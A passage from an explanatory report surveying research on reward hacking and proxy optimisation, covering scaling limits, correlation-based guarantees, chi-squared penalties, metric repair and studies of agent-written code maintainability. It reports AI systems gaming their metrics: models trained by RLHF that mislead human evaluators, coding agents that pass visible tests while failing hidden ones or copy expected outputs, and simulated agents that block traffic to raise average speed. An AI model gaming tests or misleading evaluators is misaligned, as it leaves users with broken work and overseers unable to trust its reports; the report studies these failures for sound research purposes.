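A small example of theirs shows how this can happen without a reward model. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each preferred once. A model that gives each of those two answers half the time fits the data perfectly. But so does one that nearly always gives the third answer, as long as it gives the other two equally often, because the data contain nothing about the third. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so training can move probability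 onto answers that nobody judged.

Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether training statistics could predict the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy with which a model ranked pairs of answers was clearly related to the win rate.

### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the average gain in gold reward over the starting model, Δ, can't exceed

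Δ ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pC) } ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold reward among possible answers, and K is the largest KL divergence from the starting model that the developers allow. C is the number of comparisons in the training data (the paper uses M for this, but in this report M is the metric). The symbol p is the probability that a given answer is relevant to a given question. If p is high, a comparison for one question also helps with many others. The logarithm is natural, and the smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit.

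The first term limits how much can be gained by moving a distance K. It resembles best-of-n selection, where the best of n normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean and the KL divergence is a little less than log n. The second term comes from the data. C comparisons involve at most 2C different answers, of which about 2pC are relevant to the question. The data carry no information about other answers, so the developers can do no better than pick the best of those 2pC.

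The second term grows very slowly with pC. When pC = 1,000, it limits the gain to about 3.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit to about 4.5σ, and doubling it to 7.8σ would take a pC of about eight trillion. At pC = 1,000, the two terms are equal when K is 7.6, which corresponds to picking the best of about 5,400 candidates, and moving the model further can't raise the limit.

The proof assumes that gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, and that whoever chose the pairs to compare knew nothing about their rewards. Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and the amount of data are large. The theorem doesn't predict that gold reward will fall beyond the limit, because the proxy in their construction is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the data, so its average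 always equals the average gold reward. Real reward models are worse estimates, which is why optimising them too far can lower gold reward.

Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and small reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the small models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached. If the theory is right, this peak should grow in proportion to √(log C), apart from a constant. For the smallest reward model, a curve of that form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √C and 57.1% for C.

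This is good evidence that the returns to more data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve in plain log C explained 99.0% of the variation, and statistical tests couldn't distinguish it from √(log C) at 0.6 billion parameters, though they did favour √(log C) for the two larger reward models trained on noiseless labels. Every fit had a free slope and intercept, so the experiment tested the shape of the growth but not the height of the limit. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that a language model had already produced. They leave training the model against the reward models, and human preferences, to future work.

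### Why the curve turns

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues used small artificial worlds, such as a grid that an agent has to cross, instead of language models. They wrote the true reward themselves, so they knew it exactly.

They describe an agent by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. Each agent is then a point in space, and the points for all possible agents form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction, because the total reward rises steadily as the point moves that way. Optimisation moves the point in the metric's direction until it hits a face, then along the face in whatever direction still raises the metric. If the metric and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward always rises until the point reaches a face, but it may fall afterwards.

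In a two-dimensional version, optimising M first raises H and then lowers it. Suppose the coding agent does x units of work on passing tests and y units on explaining the code, and its limited time requires 2x + y ≤ 10. Let H = x + y and M = x, so that their gradients are 45 degrees apart. Starting from x = 2 and y = 2, optimisation uses the spare time to raise x to 4, and H rises from 4 to 6. After that, each additional unit of x requires giving up two units of y. Optimisation ends at x = 5 and y = 0, where H has fallen to 5.

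Suppose the metric is instead M = x + 0.6y, which is only 14 degrees from H. When the spare time runs out, the best way to raise M is to give up x to gain y, and H rises to 10. Both metrics looked fine at the start, but a fairly small difference in angle determined where the agent ended up.

Karwowski and colleagues measure the damage by normalised drop height. They rescale true reward so that the worst possible agent gets 0 and the best gets 1, then subtract the true reward at the end of optimisation from the highest value it reached during optimisation. In the example with M = x, the drop is 0.1. In a sweep of worlds and randomly generated rewards, with 30,400 data points, they found a drop in 19.3% of experiments. Drops were less severe for agents that gave little weight to the future. The 19.3% depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often real metrics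 fail.

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the developers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the metric. At each step, they calculate the gain in M per unit of distance moved and divide it by the largest gain per unit of distance possible in any direction. They stop when this ratio drops below sin θ, because continuing would lower the value of some reward function within θ of the metric.

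This rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type and size of world. In the example, when M = x and θ = 45°, the rule stops at the peak, where H is 6. When M = x + 0.6y, it stops at almost the same place, where H is about 6.5, even if the developers know the exact angle. H would have reached 10 if they had continued, but the rule stops because some other objective at the same angle from M would have fallen, and the developers can't tell which objective is the true one.

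The guarantee fails if θ is too small, and choosing a reliable θ requires some independent knowledge of the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements. Developers of large systems would also have to approximate how often the agent takes each action in each situation, which can take substantial resources and produce noisy estimates.

### The gold reward is also a metric

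The gold model is also a reward model, so it makes mistakes too. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the question is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55. The experiment therefore counts the pothole answer as an improvement, though most people would disagree.

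Errors of this kind could make the curves too optimistic. If the small reward model shares some of the gold model's errors, optimisation can exploit them without lowering the gold reward, so real quality may start to fall before the gold reward does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't capture mismatches between the labels and what people want, and that correlations between reward models might make their results unrepresentative. Aouad and colleagues reduced the risk from correlated models by taking the gold model and the small models from different families, but they still had no human judgements to compare with.

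There is a larger gap between gold reward and long-run health. A gold model scores each answer once, as written. It might penalise code that looks confusing, but its score doesn't measure what happens when somebody tries to change that code a year later. These experiments show that optimising against a learned approximation can make its scores diverge from those of a fixed target. They don't test whether the target tracks long-run health.

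### Tests and people in place of the gold model

Several language-model experiments have used answers that people or computers could check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a metric stands in for people's approval. For programming, their metric was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because they had noticed that people with limited time tend to write simple tests. The true measure was whether the program passed all the tests, which averaged 34 per task.

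Wen and colleagues found that people given ten minutes per program approved 14.3 percentage points more of a model's programs after it was trained, but the share of correct programs barely changed. People misjudged 45.7% of programs, up from 31.3% before training. Training on two reward models for reading-comprehension questions had a similar effect. With one of them, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The gap between approval and correctness therefore grew, but correctness did not clearly fall. The trained model also wrote less readable programs, and readability is closer to the program owner's concern than correctness is.

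Correctness did fall in *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a model on legal reasoning. The model's accuracy on 320 held-out examples dropped by 43 percentage points, while its answers grew longer and gained citations and legal jargon. It got 141 examples wrong that it had got right before training, and corrected only 4. Over three early checkpoints, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 examples fell from 50% to 44% to 33% as the training reward rose. The logged KL divergence at the third checkpoint was only about 0.007, but that may be an average per token (a word or part of a word), in which case the divergence over a whole answer would be far larger.

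In code generation, *hacktrace* (2026) compares an agent's pass rate on the tests it could see with its pass rate on the full set. Seven of ten training runs finished with the agent passing at least 90% of the visible tests but only 1.7% of all tests. In seven of ten further runs, trained with an added penalty, it passed 42% to 55% of the visible tests and 23% to 45% of all tests. Picking the run with the best visible pass rate from these twenty would have selected one whose code hardly ever worked.

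Agents that take on larger programming jobs show a milder version of the same effect. *SpecBench* (2026) found that strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden test results shrank as general ability rose, but even the strongest models had one. The study compares different models, so it doesn't show how more optimisation pressure would affect any one of them. Hidden tests also measure whether a program works now, and a program can pass them all and still be hard to change.

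Models that learn to cheat on one task can also cheat on others. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which recorded true reward separately during training, found that models also cheated on two other sets of programming problems, though less often on the harder set.

However, cheating doesn't always account for much of a gain. For *X-Coder* (2026), researchers read 700 solutions by a trained model and found signs of cheating in 60, mostly expected outputs copied into the code. Of those 60, 59 failed every hidden test. The remaining one also contained a correct general solution, and the other 565 solutions that passed showed no sign of cheating. The model's benchmark score therefore came almost entirely from working code.

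These results differ partly because an imperfect metric can produce several kinds of curve. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyse questions whose answers are either correct or incorrect. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Going from one candidate to two helps if a random correct answer usually outscores a random incorrect one, but with very many candidates only the upper tails of the two score distributions matter. Accuracy can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as n grows.

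If both sets of scores are normal, accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the larger spread. The turn comes at roughly

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ),

where μc and σc are the mean and standard deviation for correct answers, and μw and σw are those for incorrect ones. Suppose the means differ by 1 and σc = 1. With σw = 1.5, the turn comes at about 7 candidates, but with σw = 1.25 it comes at about 3,000. A developer who tested only up to n = 100 would see the decline in the first case and miss it entirely in the second. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale, not the exact peak.

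Checking answers by computer introduces its own errors, which matter more as the search gets longer. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-examined mathematical solutions that an automatic checker had passed. The more attempts a model had needed before one passed, the more likely that solution was to be wrong. If a checker wrongly passes 1% of incorrect solutions, about 1% of passes are false on a problem that the model solves half the time, but about two thirds are false on a problem that it solves once in 200 attempts. Other language models used as judges underestimated how often the checker was wrong.

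## Does a strong correlation make a metric safe to optimise?

True reward may have fallen in the experiments above only because it correlated too weakly with the metric, in which case a more strongly correlated metric would have been safe.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, were among the first to test this. They used four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting Covid restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they wrote down a true objective and at least one metric that differed slightly from it, for a total of nine metrics. Some metrics gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others used a related quantity, such as average speed instead of commute time, or covered only part of the road network.

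They trained agents on these metrics and increased the optimisation pressure mainly by using larger neural networks. As the networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine metrics, and for four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size. In one traffic task, self-driving cars had to merge onto a highway, and the metric was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the highway cars greatly outnumbered the stopped ones, but the people in the stopped cars never reached their destinations. Extrapolating from the small networks would not have predicted this behaviour.

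The count of five depends on how optimisation pressure is increased. Pan and colleagues list an Atari metric that underweights smooth movement among the four that did not fail with larger networks. But when agents were trained for longer on a metric of this kind, true reward rose at first and then fell.

### How the correlation can survive

Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between M and true reward across 30 runs of the same agent, once when less than 1% of training was complete and once when the agent's metric was at its highest. The correlation was lower in the trained agents but still high in most cases, including some where true reward had fallen. It was negative only for the merging task with average speed as the metric, which also had the worst fall. The most strongly correlated pairs showed no fall, so the correlation was somewhat informative, but a clearly positive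 correlation didn't rule out a fall.

A correlation can stay high while health drops, as at checkpoint C in the earlier example, and the traffic task suggests why this might happen in practice. Suppose traffic is light, medium or heavy on different mornings, with average speeds of 60, 50 and 40 km/h and average commutes of 20, 25 and 30 minutes. The self-driving cars then start blocking the ramp, which raises the speeds to 66, 56 and 46 km/h but lengthens the commutes to 32, 37 and 42 minutes. The correlation between speed and short commutes is still perfect, because it depends only on how mornings differ from one another. Those differences come from traffic, which the agent doesn't control, and blocking the ramp adds the same 6 km/h and 12 minutes every morning.

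### Correlation under a base policy

A correlation measured after training also comes too late to justify choosing the metric. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the correlation before training, under a base policy. This is the way of acting that the designers had in mind when they picked the metric, such as ordinary human driving. The situations and actions it produces make up the reference distribution. M is an r-correlated proxy if its Pearson correlation with true reward over that distribution is r, and r is above zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for M earns less true reward than the base policy.

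This definition excludes metrics that were never any good, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also allows M and H to disagree by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches. However, a growing gap between M and H doesn't count as reward hacking as long as H stays above its starting level, which is easy to achieve when the base policy is poor.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition on five tasks. Three of them, traffic, Covid and insulin, came from earlier work by Pan and colleagues. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues had used health risk as the metric and the patient's total costs as the true objective. Laidlaw and colleagues instead made patient health the true objective and used a metric that prioritises keeping the cost of insulin low. The fourth task was to train a language model on a small reward model, with a larger one as the true objective.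 In the fifth, a robot waters tomatoes, and the metric gives it extra credit for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered.

In all five tasks, M correlated with true reward under the base policy, but optimising M without restraint lowered true reward. The table shows median true reward over five training runs. Its last two columns are for training with a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

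| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Covid | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The penalised results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because they use whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure true reward can't choose the strength that way.

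### What a correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in health. Let ΔM be the gain in average M over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of M under that policy, and define ΔH in the same way for health. Then

ΔH ≥ (1/r) · [ ΔM − √(1 − r²) · √χ² ].

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far behaviour has moved from the base policy. For each combination of situation and action, the change in probability is squared and divided by the probability under the base policy, and χ² is the sum of the results. In the earlier example of an agent with two coding styles, χ² is 0.64, compared with a KL divergence of 0.37.

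The first term in the brackets is the apparent gain in M, and the second is the most that could come from anything other than health. The part of M that health doesn't explain, M − rH, has standard deviation √(1 − r²) under the base policy. If behaviour moves by χ², the average of any quantity can change by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The unexplained part can therefore contribute at most √(1 − r²) · √χ² to the gain in M, and health must contribute at least the rest. Dividing the rest by r converts it into units of health.

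Suppose r = 0.8 and the coding agent's test results have risen by 2 standard deviations. The factor √(1 − r²) is then 0.6. If χ² = 5, up to 0.6 × √5 ≈ 1.34 of the gain could be false, which leaves 0.66. Dividing by 0.8 gives a guaranteed improvement in health of about 0.82 standard deviations. If χ² = 16, up to 2.4 could be false, which is more than the whole gain, and the lower limit on the change in health is −0.5. Health may still have risen, but a correlation of 0.8 doesn't guarantee it when χ² is above about 11.

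A weaker correlation lowers the largest possible guarantee, even though the formula divides by r. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guarantee can't exceed √χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, however much M rises. With χ² = 5, that limit is 1.12 standard deviations for r = 0.8 and 0.34 for r = 0.3.

There is no guarantee if the new policy does something the base policy never does, because χ² is then infinite. So if the company measured r on its engineers' code, the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that learns to recognise the test inputs.

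But the lack of a guarantee is not evidence of harm. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which some policy improves both M and H even though no positive guarantee is possible for any policy.

### Why the distance has to include situations

Developers of language models usually limit KL divergence, which they compute from the model's choices. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend limiting χ² divergence instead and changing what it is computed from.

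KL divergence grows slowly when a very rare output becomes common. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed score, a model learned to exceed 1,000 far more often with a KL divergence of only 0.15. The χ² divergence for the same change is about 100,000. A limit on χ² would have prevented this change, and the guarantee above would have stopped holding long before χ² reached that value.

The insulin task, in which the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give, illustrates the other problem. Laidlaw and colleagues plot a policy that tends to give slightly less than the base policy, because insulin costs money. Each dose looks almost the same as the base policy's, but the small differences add up, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range, in situations that the base policy rarely reaches. Both penalties on actions therefore failed, leaving true reward slightly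 below the base policy's −72.6 thousand even at their best strength. The chi-squared penalty on situations and actions raised it to −47.6 thousand.

A coding agent can drift in the same way. Suppose the original agent copies a block of code instead of reusing it in 1% of its edits, and the optimised agent does so in 2%. The KL divergence is only about 0.004 per edit, but after 1,000 edits the program contains about 20 copied blocks instead of 10. The original agent would produce 20 or more in only about one in 300 programs, so there is little evidence about how M relates to H in programs like that.

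The distinction matters for agents that take many steps, because each action changes what they face later. For such tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a general guarantee about true reward. The distinction doesn't matter for a chatbot that gives a single reply, since that reply has no effect on which question comes next.

For a large agent, including situations means χ² has to be estimated, because nobody can calculate exactly how often the agent reaches each one. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network to tell the two policies' situations apart and estimate χ² from its output. The guarantee holds for the true χ², so an estimate that is too low makes a policy look safer than it is.

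### Preparing for the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask what the worst possible H would be, given only that it correlates with M at r under the base policy. They calculate it exactly, which gives a tighter limit:

ΔH ≥ r · ΔM − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − ΔM²).

Health can be split into a part that moves with the metric and a part that is uncorrelated with it. The gain in M accounts for ΔM² of the movement that χ² allows, which leaves only χ² − ΔM² for the uncorrelated part to get worse. In the example with r = 0.8 and ΔM = 2, this tighter limit raises the guaranteed improvement at χ² = 5 from 0.82 to 1.0. At χ² = 16, it raises the limit from −0.5 to −0.48. Both limits reach zero at the same χ², so the tighter one doesn't extend the range of optimisation over which health is guaranteed to improve.

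Liu and colleagues then trained policies to do as well as possible against this worst case and compared them with policies trained by Laidlaw's method on the same five tasks. Worst-case health, in standard deviations relative to the base policy, improved from about −19,600 with Laidlaw's method to −268 with theirs in traffic, from −27.5 to −1.7 in the insulin task, and from −1.84 to −0.10 for the language model.

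These are large improvements, but every number is negative, as were the scores of every policy tested in all five tasks. The base policy scores exactly zero because the calculation fixes its average health. An owner who cared only about the worst case would therefore do best to keep the base policy.

The true rewards were much better than the worst case. With the settings that Liu and colleagues chose, only the policy trained by Laidlaw's method on the Covid task did worse than the base policy. Laidlaw's method earned more true reward than the main worst-case method in the traffic, tomato and language-model tasks, and less in the other two. Protecting against other objectives that could have been the true one can therefore reduce the true reward.

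More knowledge about H can produce a positive guarantee, but in Liu and colleagues' tests the guarantee depended on assuming that the metric omitted nothing relevant to health. The second version of their method assumes that health is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. With only the metric's features, worst-case health was 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the Covid task. With the true objective's features, which include commute time and political cost, it fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

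The results also depended heavily on the r they assumed in training. In traffic, their main method earned a true reward of −750 at r = 0.3 but −1,337 at r = 0.9, compared with −1,004 for the base policy. With the tomatoes, it earned 8.24 at r = 0.4 but 0.16 at r = 0.7, compared with 5.96 for the base policy. Assuming too low an r should only make training more cautious, but in traffic r = 0.1 gave −1,428, the worst result of all. Some of these failures must therefore come from imperfect training and not from the theory.

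### Repairing the metric

Developers can also correct M as they find its errors, instead of limiting how far optimisation goes. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the correction. They train an agent on the metric, then have a judge compare pairs of runs, one by the trained agent and one by a reference policy, and pick the better run in each pair. A neural network learns a correction from these choices. The researchers add it to the metric and repeat the cycle.

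The choices alone don't determine the correction, because when the metric ranks two runs the wrong way round, the network could either raise the better run's score or lower the worse one's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering, on the theory that flawed metrics mostly score bad behaviour too highly. They also discourage changes where the metric already ranks the runs correctly. They weaken both preferences over time in case the theory is wrong.

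They tested the method on four tasks (traffic, Covid, insulin and tomatoes), with three training runs for each. Agents trained on the repaired metrics beat the reference policy in all four. With the number of comparisons they allowed, the method also matched or beat every alternative, including training with penalties like Laidlaw's and learning a metric from scratch. Its advantage was smallest in traffic, where it never beat all the alternatives by a statistically significant margin. It still did well when the reference policy was an untrained network, so the reference only has to provide a useful contrast.

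Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the trained agent stops changing from one cycle to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof requires a judge who never makes mistakes and compares every run one policy can produce with every run the other can produce. In the experiments, a computer made the comparisons using the true reward, with some random error. A person judging the coding agent would have to predict which of two programs will be easier to change next year, and the experiments did not test whether people can do that.

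Optimising a repaired metric for longer can still reduce true reward. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues optimised the repaired metrics for longer than they had during the repairs, true reward held up or improved in the traffic and Covid tasks but eventually fell in the insulin task.

### How much pressure a given correlation can bear

Developers can use Laidlaw's limit to work out how strong a correlation they need for a given amount of pressure. Health cannot fall if r is at least √(1 − ΔM²/χ²). For best-of-n selection with no ties, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If M is normally distributed, the minimum values of r are as follows.

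| Candidates | Average gain in M (standard deviations) | χ² | Lowest r that rules out a fall in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49.3 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 499 | 0.99 |

A correlation of 0.8, which most people would call strong, guarantees that picking the highest scorer from up to 21 candidates won't lower health on average. With more candidates, whether health rises or falls depends on more than r. If M and H are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, picking the candidate with the highest M from 1,000 raises health by an average of 2.6 standard deviations. But by Liu's formula, another metric with the same correlation could lower it by as much as 10.7 standard deviations. In that case, health would collapse only among the very highest scorers, which are so rare under the base policy that they hardly affect r.

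So r can justify moderate selection among the kinds of output the base policy already produces, without any assumption about the shape of the errors. It can't justify a long search or training that leads to new behaviour. If the company adopts the optimised agent and then optimises again, that agent becomes the base policy, and the company has to measure r again on that agent's code.

The r in these formulas is also the true correlation, which developers can only estimate. If they measured 0.8 on 30 pieces of code, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.62 to 0.90. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end to be cautious, and a correlation of 0.62 is enough for only 8 candidates.

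## Does code that passes its tests stay easy to maintain?

The owner in the running example wants to know how easily people will be able to change the program next year. A researcher can get part of the answer sooner by requesting a new change and seeing whether it succeeds. Three groups did this in 2026, using coding agents both to write the code and to make the next change. Two of the groups disagree about whether agent-written code that passes its tests still causes trouble.

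### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems that grow over a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and the program it has written so far, but no memory of writing it. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. It then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, then searches based on code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes every part of the tool to handle only Python at the first stage will have a lot to rewrite at the second. The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, so the agent chooses the design, and it never sees the tests.

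Besides running the tests, Orlanski and colleagues calculate two health indicators from the code. The first, structural erosion, is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function f has a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √lines(f)

CC(f) is the function's cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it, and lines(f) is its number of lines of code. Then

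Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions).

Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 12 and 100 lines, and four functions with a CC of 5 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 120 and the others 25 each, so erosion is 120/220, or about 0.55. Splitting the large function into two, with CCs of 6 and 7, would reduce erosion to zero, whether or not it made the program easier to follow.

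The second indicator is the share of lines that match any of 137 patterns of wasteful code or that duplicate the structure of other lines. A line that does both counts once:

Verbosity = (lines that are wasteful, duplicated or both) / (all lines).

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the agent wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options instead of one shared helper.

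Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34 for the projects, and an average verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.19. Among projects with enough history to judge, erosion rose in 53% and verbosity in 68%, so growing verbosity is nearly as common in human projects as in agents' programs. Erosion rose faster in the agents' code, by 0.026 per step compared with a median of 0.005 for the projects. But the steps are hard to compare, because an agent's step adds a whole feature to a small new program, while a human step is the interval between two sampled changes in a project that may be many years old.

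Prompting models to avoid bad coding habits reduced erosion but generally did little to slow the decline in quality. Orlanski and colleagues gave three GPT models a prompt that listed habits to avoid, such as heavy nesting and needless checks. Average erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT 5.3 Codex, from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT 5.4 and from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT 5.5. But quality generally still declined from stage to stage at about the same rate as without the prompt, except for GPT 5.4, whose code improved over the course of a problem.

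It's less clear that any of this made later changes harder. No agent completed a whole problem, and the best one, GPT 5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of stages. Agents passed the core tests at 64.6% of stages at the start of a problem but only 35.5% at the end, while the cost per stage more than doubled. But the later stages may simply be harder, and the program is larger by then.

Two other results suggest that erosion was not much of an obstacle. Erosion had a correlation of −0.018 with the pass rate at the next stage and 0.167 with that stage's cost. Program length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. And when the prompt more than halved GPT 5.5's erosion, the share of stages the model fully passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The prompt also changes what the agent spends its effort on, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of erosion, but if erosion were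 a serious obstacle, reducing it should have brought some improvement.

Across the 15 models, those that passed more stages tended to write less eroded code, with a correlation of about −0.47 between the published averages. That correlation disappears without GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5. As with SpecBench, though, this compares different models rather than different amounts of training.

### The same task on human code and agent code

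In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) test whether inherited code makes a task harder by running the same task on different code, a method they call CodeThread. They start from an existing benchmark task, such as fixing a bug in a real project. They empty the bodies of the relevant functions, keep the names and inputs, and have an agent rewrite the bodies from a written description. They use the agent's version only if it passes every test the human version passed and it doesn't already solve the benchmark task. The same agent then attempts the task twice, once on the human version and once on its own.

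They tested four models on four benchmarks, making 16 comparisons. The agent did worse on agent code in 12 of them, equally well in one and better in three. The largest gap was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks often involve several files. The published rates cover 406 tasks that qualified for all four models. Weighting these rates by the number of tasks gives an average gap of about 5.5 points, with individual models ranging from zero for GPT-5 to 9.6 for GLM 4.7.

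In most pairs, both attempts succeeded or both failed. Across the full results, the outcomes differed in 454 pairs, and in 64.3% of those the attempt on human-written code succeeded. A split that uneven would be very unlikely if who wrote the code made no difference.

The usual measures of complexity and length, applied to the inherited code, did not predict which version would lead to success on the next task. The odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high when the agent's version handled bad input or errors differently from the human version, for example by silently substituting an empty value where the human code would have reported an error. The earlier tests hadn't checked this behaviour, but the next task could depend on it. Such differences explain only part of the gap, though. Patel and colleagues had a language model examine 262 cases in which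 only the human version led to success, and it traced the failing test to a difference of this kind in 20.6% of them.

Parts of the design may favour the human code. The filter removes agent code that already solves the next task, which could have been the best starting point. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the sample. They say the filter keeps most tasks, but their results for SWE-bench Verified cover only 186 to 233 of its 441 eligible tasks, depending on the model. The next task and its tests also come from a project that grew out of the human code.

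### The same task on two histories

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, compare sequences of changes using SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode consists of three changes that the project's developers made, in their original order. An agent makes all three, building on its own work each time. It also attempts the second and third changes starting from the developers' code. The instructions, the agent and the hidden tests are the same in both cases, so the average difference in results measures the effect of building on the agent's own earlier changes. Five coding systems, each run with two language models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

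Both attempts at the first change start from identical code, so comparing them gives a check on chance. Their success rates differed by 1.8 points, in favour of the runs that went on to build on the agent's own work. On later changes, agents' success rate was 5.6 points lower when building on their own earlier code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). The gap was 14.0 points when the tests for earlier changes also had to pass. The table groups the pairs of attempts by the state of the agent's own earlier code. The first three columns of results count an attempt as successful only if the earlier tests also pass.

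| Agent's inherited code | Pairs | Success on developers' history | Success on agent's history | Difference (points) | Difference on the new task alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes earlier tests, new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

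In two thirds of the pairs, the agent started from code that already failed an earlier test. It almost never repaired the failure, but it had never seen the tests. In 28% of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change at the preceding step, so the code it inherited lacked that step's work. Much of the 21.9-point difference also follows from the definition of success, which counts an inherited failure against the next attempt.

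Inherited failures also made the new task harder. In one episode, an agent had to make a program accept text directly instead of from a file. Its code lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, and failed the tests. Later, when the agent had to let another part of the program accept text, it read its own faulty code and copied the approach. The same agent solved that task when working on the developers' code.

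The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed the earlier tests. The difference in the last row is +2.7 points (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). Pan, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave behind is mainly failing tests, and that code that keeps passing those tests is as good a starting point as the developers' own. The evidence is a little weaker for the new task alone, where the interval is −3.8 to +1.6, so a modest disadvantage is still possible.

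They also looked for warning signs in the code that passed. They measured six properties of the agent's earlier change relative to the developers' version, including its complexity, its size and how many other parts of the program depended on it. None of the six predicted where the agent's history would cause a failure, but there were only 36 such failures, so the estimates are very imprecise. The data are consistent with anything from a ninefold decrease to a fivefold increase in the odds of such a failure for each standard deviation of added complexity. Complexity may well matter, because simpler code was associated with success on tasks that the agent had failed when working on the developers' code.

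### Why the two paired studies disagree

In CodeThread, the inherited agent code had also passed the existing tests, but agents did about 5.5 points worse on it. SWE-Maintain's interval excludes a loss of more than half a point, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two results. The studies also differ in design in ways that could affect the results.

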